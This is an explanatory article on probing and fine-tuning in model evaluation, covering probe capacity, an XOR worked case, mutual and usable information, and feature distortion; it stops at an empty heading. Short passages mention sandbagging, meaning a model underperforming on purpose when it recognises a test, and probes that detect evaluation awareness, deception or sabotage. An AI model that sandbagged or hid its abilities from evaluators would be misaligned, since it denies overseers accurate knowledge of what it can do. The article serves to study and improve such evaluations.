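# Probe capacity and fine-tuning in model evaluation: how to measure a frozen model without teaching it the answer

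## Probes, fine-tuning and the ways they mislead

Probing tests what information a trained neural network carries. An investigator runs the network on many inputs, records the numbers it computes along the way, and trains a small predictor, the probe, to guess some property of the input from those numbers alone. If the probe guesses well on new inputs, the investigator takes this as evidence that the network's internal state contained information about the property. In fine-tuning, the investigator trains the network itself a little further on examples of a task, then tests what it can do. Evaluators of AI systems use both methods, but the training can teach the probe or the network what the evaluator was trying to find in the original network.

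We might want to know whether the internal state of a language model, a network that predicts text, records that a word is a noun. The word alone doesn't settle this, since "run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run". The model breaks its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. It does this in stages, called layers, each of which computes new lists from those of the stage before. The list for one token at one layer is that token's *representation*, a vector h. How a layer computes depends on the model's weights, the numbers adjusted by training. A *frozen model* is one whose weights stay fixed for the whole evaluation.

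To train a noun probe, the evaluator collects sentences in which linguists have marked every word as noun or not, runs the frozen model on them, and stores the vector h for each word at a chosen layer. A *linear probe* computes one weighted sum, w·h + c, and predicts "noun" when the sum exceeds zero. Training adjusts w and c but not the model's weights. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this geometrically as a search for a hyperplane, a flat surface with the nouns on one side and everything else on the other. A richer probe adds a hidden layer, which computes several intermediate sums and sets the negative ones to zero, so the dividing surface can bend. *Probe capacity* is the range of functions the probe can learn. It depends on the probe's form and size, the amount of training data, and regularisation, meaning any penalty or restriction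 that discourages or prevents complicated solutions.

### Origins and present use

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical survey of the method, dates the first studies of this kind to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which give each word one vector whatever its context. A year later, Alain and Bengio (2016) named the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a probe at each of many layers of image classifiers to predict the picture's category, and blocked the training signal from flowing back into the model. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

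In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Part of that fall comes from how the probes were designed. To keep them small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole picture, so the probe at the input received three numbers and the probe at the last block received 2,048.

Probes now run in commercial products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and this research informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only added computation is the probe itself. The best probes in the paper performed about as well as a prompted language model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)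 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also describes a probe that screens all of Fable's traffic and passes whatever it flags as cyber-related to a larger classifier.

Safety researchers use probes to check whether a model internally distinguishes a test from ordinary use. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) extracted that distinction with linear probes and offered the technique to auditing bodies. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the two were linearly separable at some layers of every model it examined. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) is closest to the noun example. It trained a linear probe and a hidden-layer probe at each layer to predict a word's base form and its inflection, such as plural or past tense.

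An evaluator who uses a probe to draw conclusions about a model has to know whether the model computed the answer itself or the probe learned to compute it from the model's activations. The distinction hardly matters to a company that wants a cheap alarm, because it can judge the probe by its mistakes on realistic traffic.

### Distorted measurements and altered models

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags from the representations of ELMo, an earlier language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy. They asked whether such accuracy shows that the representations encode parts of speech, or only that the probe has learned to tag words.

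*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post on the same work, uses an invented language to show how the second can happen. Linguists sort the language's words into three classes, Q, R and S, but the model's representation makes only a two-way distinction, which does not separate R from S. If the vector also carries the identity of each word, as one would expect of a real model's vectors, a probe can memorise from its training labels which words are R and which are S. The probe's output then separates R from S even though the model does not. The post proposes comparing a probe to a craftsperson instead of a thermometer, because a craftsperson's results depend on skill as well as materials.

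Training a probe does not change the model, so any error is in the measurement. The evaluator can run another test on the stored vectors, using a smaller probe or a control task with random labels, which a probe can fit only by memorising them.

Fine-tuning changes the model being measured. If f is the function that the model computes up to some layer, and training moves its weights from θ to θ′, a sentence x that gave the vector f(x; θ) now gives f(x; θ′). If an evaluator fine-tunes the language model on labelled nouns and it then identifies them perfectly, that result describes the new model. The original model may have already distinguished nouns, or it may only have had information that the extra training used to build the distinction, and a noun probe on the new vectors can't show which. The change can also be large, and it can distort features of the original model that are unrelated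 to the task. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* gives an example of further training changing what a probe reads. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, progressively sharpened the models' internal distinction between tests and ordinary use.

Evaluators still fine-tune because a model may have a *latent capability*, an ability it does not show under ordinary prompting. Bringing out such an ability is called *elicitation*. The language model might fail a noun quiz because the format is unfamiliar. It might also do badly on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) identifies this as a danger once models can recognise tests. Anthropic checked for sandbagging in Mythos 5.1 by having a grader model rate 800 transcripts sampled from its tests of dangerous biological, chemical and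 cyber capabilities. None scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This kind of review can catch visible signs of sandbagging, but it cannot establish how well the model would have done after a little training on the task.

A probe can also be too weak to detect information that is present, which leads the evaluator to report that it is absent. Belinkov quotes several early studies that took low probe accuracy to mean that the property was missing, or at least unusable. In safety work, missing information that is present may be the more serious mistake. *Telling FIBS* (2026), on detecting sabotage and deception, notes that earlier simple probes targeted a narrow class of deception, while newer findings suggest that models represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once. It concludes that a general detector probably needs a more expressive probe and more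 varied training data. Researchers disagree about whether a bigger probe is also better for describing a model.

### A worked case: exclusive or

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b, each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. The label to predict is a XOR b ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| a | b | a XOR b | Best linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
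|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |

A linear probe predicts 1 when w₁a + w₂b + c > 0. To get the two middle rows right, it needs w₂ + c > 0 and w₁ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. To get the outer rows right, it needs c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. Both cannot hold, so every linear probe misses at least one row. The best possible accuracy is therefore 75%, which the weights w₁ = w₂ = 1 with c = −½ achieve. Ordinary training does worse, because the usual loss function, cross-entropy, is lowest here when both weights are zero and the probe gives every input a probability of one half. The evaluator would then see no signal.

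Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem. If the first computes u = max(0, a + b) and the second computes v = max(0, a + b − 1), then u − 2v equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four rows, and the probe scores 100%.

Whether the model represents a XOR b depends on what "represents" means. If it means that the activation determines the XOR, then the model does represent it, because a and b determine their XOR. If it means that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates gives the XOR, then the model does not. If it means that the model computes the XOR and uses it later, the probe's perfect score is no evidence either way, because the probe itself combined a and b. If the activation also had a third coordinate holding the product ab, a linear probe would score 100%, because a + b − 2ab equals the XOR on every row. The activation would carry no more information than before, since a and b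 determine ab, but the model would have done a step that the probe previously had to do.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested whether the activations of Othello-GPT, a model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, record the state of the board. Linear probes did poorly, but a probe with one hidden layer did much better. There was good reason to credit the model for this gain, because the probe's extra capacity could not have produced it alone. On a copy of the network with random weights, the same probe got about 26% of its predictions wrong, which was hardly better than a linear probe.

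*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* recounts later work by Nanda and colleagues, who changed the label instead of the probe. They used linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white, and the probes succeeded. The first attempt had in effect required a linear probe to compute an XOR, as in the toy case. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move or if White is about to move, but not if both are true.

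Linear probes can sometimes read XORs from real models. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of small artificial networks, cites an observation by Marks (2024) that models commonly have directions corresponding to the XOR of two input features. These directions can mislead an evaluator who trains a probe for feature a only on examples where b is 0. On those examples a and a XOR b always agree, so the probe may learn either one, but they give opposite answers when b is 1. In the study's own network a linear readout could recover both, but the XOR needed weights as large as 13.3, while the plain feature needed at most 4. A penalty on large weights would therefore tend to make the probe favour the plain feature.

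### Lossless encodings

The hidden-layer probe's success on XOR is one case of a general result. Suppose the model's map f from inputs to representations never sends two different inputs to the same vector. The encoding is then lossless, meaning that the vector h determines the input x. For any labelling t of the inputs, the function g(h) = t(f⁻¹(h)) recovers x from h and looks up its label. This function is always right, whatever the model has or has not learned about t. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task on a lossless encoding. The blog post compares the model to a camera, which has not learned to recognise objects just because a neural network can classify its photographs.

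Testing the probe on new sentences gives only partial protection. Nouns follow rules, and a probe that learns those rules from its labelled examples will also apply them correctly to new sentences. If t were instead assigned at random to each sentence, the probe would need a label for every possible sentence and would fail on new ones.

Real language models come close to the lossless case. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) concerns the map from prompts to internal vectors, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, meets all the conditions for a proof of losslessness. No two token sequences give GPT-2 the same set of last-layer vectors. A noun probe may still fail, for two reasons. Recovering the text from the vectors takes more computation than a small probe can perform. Also, in a model that reads from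 left to right, the vector at a word depends only on the text up to that word. In "The old man the boats", "man" is a verb, but nothing in "The old man" shows this, so no probe of any size could read it from the vector at "man".

If nearly all the information is present at every layer, its amount cannot be what distinguishes one layer from another. Alain and Bengio wanted to explain why linear probes nevertheless did better on later layers. By the data processing inequality, when Z is computed from Y, and Y from X, Z can carry no more information about X than Y does. This is written I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information. Later layers therefore contain no more information than earlier ones about whether a photograph shows a lion. Alain and Bengio's explanation is that the information becomes more convenient to use with depth. They compared a picture of a lion with a printout of raw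 image data in hexadecimal code. The printout holds more information, but only the picture would help a person escape the lion in time.

If a probe can easily read information from a network, that doesn't prove the network learned it either. Alain and Bengio also placed probes in a small network for recognising handwritten digits before any training, when its weights were all random. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% on those random features alone.

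## Deciding what the score is supposed to mean

Suppose a noun probe scores 97% on new sentences. The evaluator might report that the activations contain the information, that a simple predictor can extract it, that the model's next layer could extract it, or that the model relies on it. These claims call for different probes, and no probe score is enough to show that the model relies on the information. The evaluator should therefore write down the question before choosing the probe's size, and preferably before seeing any scores, because afterwards it is tempting to pick whichever claim the score seems to support. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) argues that a raw probe score has no fixed meaning, and chooses its points of comparison based on the scientific question, independently of the scores.

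### The case for the largest probe

Many researchers preferred small probes because a small probe might find structure in a representation but could not learn the whole task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that evaluators should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. They took the purpose of probing to be estimating how much information a representation R carries about a label T, and they measured this by mutual information:

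I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

H(T) is the entropy of the label, the average uncertainty about it without access to the representation. A yes-or-no label with equal odds has an entropy of 1 bit. H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor given R. If R determines the label, H(T|R) is zero and the mutual information equals H(T).

Nobody has the ideal predictor, because it would need the true probability p(t|r) of every label given every vector. The evaluator has a probe, which assigns its own probabilities q(t|r). The probe's cross-entropy, H_q(T|R) = −E[log q(t|r)], is its average penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. Since log p equals log q plus log(p/q), the remaining uncertainty splits into two parts:

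H(T|R) = −E[log q(t|r)] − E[log(p(t|r)/q(t|r))] = H_q(T|R) − KL(p‖q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is never smaller than H(T|R), and therefore:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

Every probe thus gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the bound falls short by exactly the KL term. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound, whatever its size. The cross-entropy here is measured on new examples, because a large probe could reach zero on its own training examples by memorising random labels.

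In the XOR case from the previous section, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. The trained linear probe gives every input a probability of one half, so its cross-entropy is also 1 bit and its lower bound on the mutual information is zero. The probe with two hidden units can bring its cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero, so its bound approaches 1 bit, which is the correct answer.

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe's high accuracy means that the representation is informative or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy. They argued that a probe that learns the task better comes closer to p(t|r), so it estimates mutual information more accurately. Their derivation is sound, and an evaluator who wants to know the mutual information should follow their advice, but the dispute is over whether that quantity is worth knowing.

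### Why the total says little about the model

Pimentel and colleagues themselves drew an awkward consequence from their definition. They studied BERT, a language model that computes a vector for each word using the whole sentence, and assumed that its encoding is lossless, so that some function BERT⁻¹ recovers the sentence S from its vectors. The data processing inequality applies both to the step from sentence to vectors and to the step back:

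I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S)

The two ends are equal, so the middle must equal them too. BERT's vectors therefore hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and an evaluator can know this without training a probe. A perfect probe would measure how far a sentence determines its parts of speech, which is a fact about the language, so it would give the same score for every lossless model.

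For left-to-right models, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that a model with random weights almost certainly loses no information about its input, and that ordinary training preserves this property. A perfect probe therefore could not distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. The paper also gives an algorithm that recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2's internal vectors. At each position, it runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. Information can therefore count as "present" even when extracting it requires running the model repeatedly.

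This weak sense of "present" is sometimes the right one. A company that stores activations may need to know whether they expose its users' messages, and an attacker could use any decoder. The paper concludes that stored activations deserve the same legal protection as the text. But the total amount of information doesn't help an evaluator describe what a model has learned.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied to Pimentel and colleagues by rearranging the same identity:

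H_q(T|R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q)

H(T) does not depend on the representation or the probe. A low cross-entropy can therefore come from an informative representation or from a probe that closely fits the true probabilities, as Hewitt and Liang had distinguished. The losslessness result strengthens this reply. If two layers are both lossless, I(T;R) is the same for both, so any difference between their probes' scores comes entirely from the KL term. Pimentel and colleagues treat that term as estimation error, yet it is the only part of the score that can distinguish the layers. *Before the Choice* (2026) accordingly sets a different goal for such studies, to find out how a model represents and organises information already in its input.

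### Gain over a control function

Pimentel and colleagues also proposed a baseline. A control function c reduces each representation to something poorer, and the gain is the information lost in the reduction:

G(T,R,c) = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

Their control functions kept each word's identity and discarded its context, so the gain measured what context adds. To estimate it, they trained one probe on BERT's vectors and another on the control's, then subtracted the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's. For each probe, they trained 50 networks with different settings and kept the one that did best on validation data.

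The experiments covered eleven languages and two tasks. In the first, the probe predicted a word's part of speech. In the second, it predicted the grammatical relation between two linked words. For example, "love" is the subject in "love is blind" but the object in "greed can blind love". One control used fastText, which provides one ready-made vector per word. The other, called one-hot, gave each word an arbitrary code, so the probe had to learn about every word from scratch.

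| Task | Control | Languages in which BERT beat the control | Gain as a share of H(T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | fastText | 5 of 11 | −4.2% to 8.8% |
| Part of speech | one-hot | 11 of 11 | 6.9% to 31.4% |
| Grammatical relation | fastText | 11 of 11 | 1.2% to 12.2% |
| Grammatical relation | one-hot | 11 of 11 | 11.9% to 33.7% |

For English parts of speech, the entropy of the labels, H(T), was 3.61 bits. The BERT probe had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits and the fastText probe 0.39, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of H(T). Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a word's identity mostly determines its part of speech, which makes this a poor task for studying context. They also concluded that BERT encodes at most 12% more information about syntax than a simple baseline, but that figure is a percentage of H(T) and holds only for the fastText control.

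A true gain cannot be negative, because the control function only removes information. In the six languages with negative gains, the BERT probe must have been further from its ideal than the fastText probe was from its own, as the paper explains. Comparing the two controls gives more evidence of this problem. A one-hot code identifies the word exactly, so in principle it carries at least as much information as a fastText vector computed from that word. Yet the one-hot probe had higher cross-entropy than the fastText probe in every language and on both tasks. For Tamil parts of speech, with only 6,329 training words, it was 1.57 bits against 0.47. The experiment was largely measuring how easily a probe could learn from each kind of vector with the data available. Pimentel and colleagues ended by urging the field to define "ease of extraction", which they had not attempted to do.

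Zhu and Rudzicz argued that gain is nearly equivalent to selectivity, which compares a probe's real task with a random-label task. Across the more than 10,000 probe settings they tested, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.09 to 0.16. They counted this as agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlated about as weakly. With correlations this low, the two criteria may pick different probes.

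Gain compares a score with a baseline below it. Garg adds a ceiling, the best prediction that anyone could make from the full input. By the data processing inequality no representation can beat this ceiling, so the inequality gives the evaluator a useful reference point. The floor is what a chosen set of simple inputs already predicts, and the result is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

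(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small models trained to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, where both limits could be calculated exactly. When the mix of data changed, the probe's R², the share of variation it explained, fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less of the information. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 82% of the range between them, compared with 78% before. The model's representation had kept about the same share of the available information.

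### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define information in a way that accounts for how easy it is to use. Their example is an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text but is useless until someone decrypts it.

They begin with a predictive family V, the set of predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear probes. H_V(T|R) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of V can achieve given R, and H_V(T) is the lowest that any member can achieve without it. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

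I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

V must include predictors that ignore R, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information, so Pimentel and colleagues' account is the special case with no limit on the probe.

In the XOR example, let V be the linear probes. The coordinates a and b give 0 bits of usable information about a XOR b. When the model adds a third coordinate holding the product ab, the usable information rises to 1 bit, although the mutual information was already 1 bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, so usable information does not obey the data processing inequality. If V is instead the probes with two hidden units, the usable information is 1 bit with or without the product. In these terms, the later layers in Alain and Bengio's networks held more linearly usable information.

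A linear probe is a natural estimator of linearly usable information but a poor estimator of mutual information. The evaluator has to name V, the family of allowed probes, when reporting the result, since "the model represents nouns" and "a linear probe can read nouns from layer 8" are different claims. A small V also makes the estimate more reliable. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that grows with the richness of V and typically shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of examples.

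V-information assumes that the evaluator finds the best predictor in V, which may take more labels than anyone has. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, therefore made the number of labels part of the definition. Both had worked on the 2020 paper, and they now granted that with unlimited data and computation "there is no point in using pre-trained functions". Their measure, Bayesian mutual information, is how much a representation improves the predictions of a learner that starts with stated beliefs and has seen N labelled examples. It can be negative. With very few labels, the learner overfit to BERT's long vectors and did worse than one that used only the overall frequency of each label. As N grows, the measure approaches V-information. An evaluator who claims that a property is easy to read should therefore state the number of labels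 or, better, show how the score changes as labels are added.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to whole data sets. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data, and computation can increase it too. Measuring it requires no labels, so it is better suited to choosing training data than to testing whether a model represents a particular property.

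### Matching the probe to the model

Usable information leaves the choice of V to the evaluator. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes taking V from the model instead. To estimate how much a component could extract from the vectors it receives, the evaluator builds a probe with the same architecture as the component and trains new weights for it. V is then the set of functions the component could compute under some setting of its weights. The probe is linear at the last layer of a language model, where a linear map turns the vector into a score for each possible token, but takes other forms earlier in the network.

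They applied the principle to attention heads, the components that let a transformer, the architecture behind BERT and most language models, combine vectors from different words. A head computes a score for each pair of words i and j:

α_ij = (K r_i)ᵀ(Q r_j)

K and Q are weight matrices. The head then converts the scores for each word i into positive attention weights w_ij that add up to 1. The probe used these attention weights to predict a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. To get a tree's probability, the probe multiplied the attention weights on all the tree's links, then divided the result by the sum of these products over all possible trees.

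An English sentence carries an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree on average. At the best layer of each model, the probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT (90%), 27.7 from ALBERT (89%) and 25.5 from RoBERTa (82%). It could not do the same with an untrained network of BERT's design. A more restricted probe, which forced K and Q to be equal, recovered only 23 bits at best, so an evaluator who used it would have underestimated how much an attention head could extract. The 31.2-bit estimate came from another trained network, so the percentages depend on how good that network was.

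Pimentel and colleagues then put the attention weights from BERT's heads into the same formula. No head produced weights that closely resembled a syntax tree, although several heads together might. They note that their method gives only an upper bound on what the model extracts, and they consider it more interesting to ask what the model actually extracts. The bound also applies to only one component at a time. The remaining layers together can compute far more than a single head, so information that the next head cannot extract may still affect the output.

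*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) derives a family of probes from the model's final step. Suppose two models compute their output scores linearly from their final vectors and give identical scores for every input. Under standard conditions, an invertible linear map, plus a shift if the output step has constant terms, turns one model's final vectors into the other's. A family of probes should be able to make the same predictions from either set of vectors. Otherwise a property could look readable in one model but not in the other.

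Lee and Kondor prove that, among families of functions that form a finite-dimensional linear space, only polynomials up to a fixed degree pass this test. Linear probes are the degree-1 case, and degree 2 adds products of coordinates, which are enough to compute XOR. On a task about agreement between tokens, a compact degree-2 probe beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points of AUROC, a measure of how well scores separate two classes. Hidden-layer probes also adapt to a change of coordinates, and they fall outside the theorem only because their functions do not form a linear space, so the theorem does not show that they are unsound. The argument about twin models covers only the final layer.

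### Five questions to choose from

None of these probes can show that the model uses the information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes between the availability of information and its causal use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a representation may hold leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never access. To test use, the evaluator has to change the representation and see whether the output changes.

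Capacity remains a problem in such tests. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) swapped parts of language models' internal state between inputs to test whether the models followed a given algorithm. A trained map determined which parts to swap. With powerful enough maps, even models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly, though they could not do the task.

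Evaluators concerned with misuse may want to know what someone could get from the model by training it further. Testing the frozen model cannot show this, so they fine-tune it with stated limits on data and computation.

| Question | What to use as the predictor | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Is it present at all? | The strongest probe available, of any size | At least this much information is there. A low score may only mean that the probe was too weak. |
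| Is it easy to read? | A small family of probes and a set number of labels, both chosen in advance | How much that family can use with that many labels |
| Could the model's next layer read it? | A probe with the same architecture as the component that receives the representation | An estimate of the most that component could extract |
| Does the model use it? | The model itself, after the evaluator changes the representation | Whether the change affects the output |
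| Could someone with a training budget bring it out? | The model itself, fine-tuned within that budget | What the model can do after the training, including anything the training taught it |

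## How fine-tuning changes the features under test

An evaluator who wants to describe a model as it stands has good reason to keep it frozen. Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on a task while damaging features the original model had, and the damage tends to show only on inputs unlike the training examples. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explained how this happens in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* and called it feature distortion.

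### The mechanism

The paper's simplest model has two linear steps, f(x) = v·Bx. The matrix B turns the input x into features, and the *head* v takes a weighted sum of those features. Pretraining supplies B. The head is new for each task and usually starts at zero or at random values. Linear probing trains v and leaves B frozen, while fine-tuning trains both.

For a training example with the correct answer y, the squared error is (v·Bx − y)². Its gradient with respect to B is

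2(v·Bx − y) v xᵀ

Each training step subtracts a small multiple of this matrix from B. If another input u is at right angles to x, the step changes its features Bu by a multiple of v xᵀu, which is zero because xᵀu is zero. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of x but not those of u. With many training examples, the same holds for any u at right angles to all of them. The head adapts to the changed features, so it can give wrong answers on inputs whose features did not change.

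A two-dimensional example shows the error. Suppose the true rule adds the two coordinates of the input, so its weights are (1, 1). The pretrained B is a single row, (0.707, 0.707), which already points in the right direction, and v is a single number. The only training example is x = (1, 0) with y = 1.

A linear probe has to satisfy 0.707v = 1, so v = 1.414. The combined weights vB are then (1, 1), which is the true rule.

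In fine-tuning, the second entry of B stays at 0.707, because the training input is zero in that position. Call the first entry b, let v start at 0, and make the training steps infinitely small. Then

dv/dt = −2(vb − 1)b and db/dt = −2(vb − 1)v

Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by b makes their right-hand sides equal, so v² − b² never changes. It starts at 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Training ends when vb = 1, and substituting v = 1/b gives b⁴ − 0.5b² − 1 = 0. The solution is b = 1.132 and v = 0.884.

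| Method | v | B | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning from v = 0 | 0.884 | (1.132, 0.707) | 1 | 0.62 |

Both methods fit the training example perfectly, but the fine-tuned model is wrong at (0, 1). Stopping early would not help, because v only rises during training and the prediction at (0, 1) is closest to 1 at the end. The tuned features also weight the first coordinate 1.6 times as much as the second, although the original model weighted them equally.

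Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for linear networks of this kind. If the pretrained features are good and the head starts far from its ideal value, the error on inputs outside the span of the training data stays above a positive bound throughout fine-tuning. The proof also suggests a remedy, which is to train a linear probe first and start fine-tuning from its head. In the example, v would start at 1.414, so vb − 1 would be zero and fine-tuning would leave the weights unchanged.

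### The 2022 experiments

Kumar and colleagues then trained deep image classifiers on six datasets. They tested the classifiers on new images of the same kind (in-distribution) and on ten sets of images of a different kind (out-of-distribution). For example, they trained one classifier on sketches and tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings. They trained another on satellite images of North America and tested it on images of Africa and Europe.

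| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The gap was widest for the classifier trained on sketches, at 79.7% for linear probing and 55.5% for fine-tuning. The training sets ranged from about 20,000 images to more than a million, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the pattern. Choosing the stopping point and learning rate on the out-of-distribution test data, which would normally be cheating, raised fine-tuning only to 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

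They also measured how far fine-tuning moved each image's features. On one animal dataset, the average distance was 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for out-of-distribution images. The in-distribution features moved farther, as the theory predicts, but the out-of-distribution features moved almost 90% as far, presumably because real photographs have much in common and are seldom at right angles to one another. Training a probe before fine-tuning cut both distances to about 0.001, and across the datasets it reduced the movement by a factor of 10 to 100.

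Fine-tuning did better than linear probing out of distribution when the pretrained features were poorer. With an older pretrained model, it scored 71% on the animal dataset, against 66% for linear probing. It also did better when the shift was small, scoring 92.3% against 82.7% on CIFAR-10.1, a test set built to resemble the training set closely.

### Later tests on language and vision models

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to transformers and tested RoBERTa on 13 text-classification datasets. Probing first again gave smaller feature changes and better accuracy than plain fine-tuning, and they found another reason why. Probing gives the head large weights, so small changes in the features are enough to correct the model's output. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, the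 head's norm rose from 0.78 to 31. Probing first also made the model more overconfident. The worst gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy was 64 percentage points, compared with 53 after plain fine-tuning, though rescaling the outputs reduced it to 14.

Image forensics gives partial support. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) trained DINOv3, a large pretrained image model, to find manipulated regions in pictures. With only 5,123 training images, full fine-tuning was unstable, and average F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 0.221 for the small version and 0.110 for the base version. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) used 720,000 images and still found that fine-tuning did no better than a linear probe on images from unfamiliar generators. In federated learning, where many users each tune a shared model, *A Closer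 Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) found that larger feature distortions went with larger drops in accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues expected the problem to grow as pretraining improves. Consistent with this, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that with longer pretraining, fine-tuned models kept improving on the kind of dialogue they were tuned on, while their loss on another set of dialogues levelled off or rose slightly.

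The clearest contradiction comes from *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025). They tuned PaliGemma-3B, a model that answers questions about images, and tested it on nine shifted datasets. They used LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and trains a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. The untuned model averaged 37.2%, linear probing 55.0%, probing then tuning 59.3%, and plain tuning 62.6%. Huang and colleagues suggest that tuning was safe here because it kept the structure and training objective of pretraining, whereas an image classifier gets a new head. This is consistent with the theory, in which a poorly initialized head causes the damage. An evaluator therefore cannot assume the 2022 result holds for a generative model that is tuned to produce text, as it was in pretraining.

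Fine-tuning can even repair features. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that, before tuning, the features of one model that reads tissue slides clustered by the hospital that made the slide (agreement score 0.46) and not at all by whether the tissue was cancerous. After tuning, they clustered by biological class (0.67). *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also improved robustness in every model it tested, although several models became less well calibrated. Hospitals should welcome such changes, but someone who studied the tuned features to learn what the original model had picked up would get the wrong answer, because tuning had reorganised them around the property of interest.

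In language models, narrow tuning also shifts features on text unrelated to the task. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had given a false belief, a secret word or some other oddity. It subtracted the original model's activations from the tuned model's on the first five tokens of random web text, then averaged over 10,000 samples. The averages reflected the subject of the tuning. For example, the differences for a model tuned on false facts about baking decoded to words such as "culinary". Safety researchers often test probes on models like these, and a probe could score well by detecting this constant bias. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the tuning data mostly removed the bias, but sometimes made the model learn the intended oddity less well.

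### A good fit from poor features

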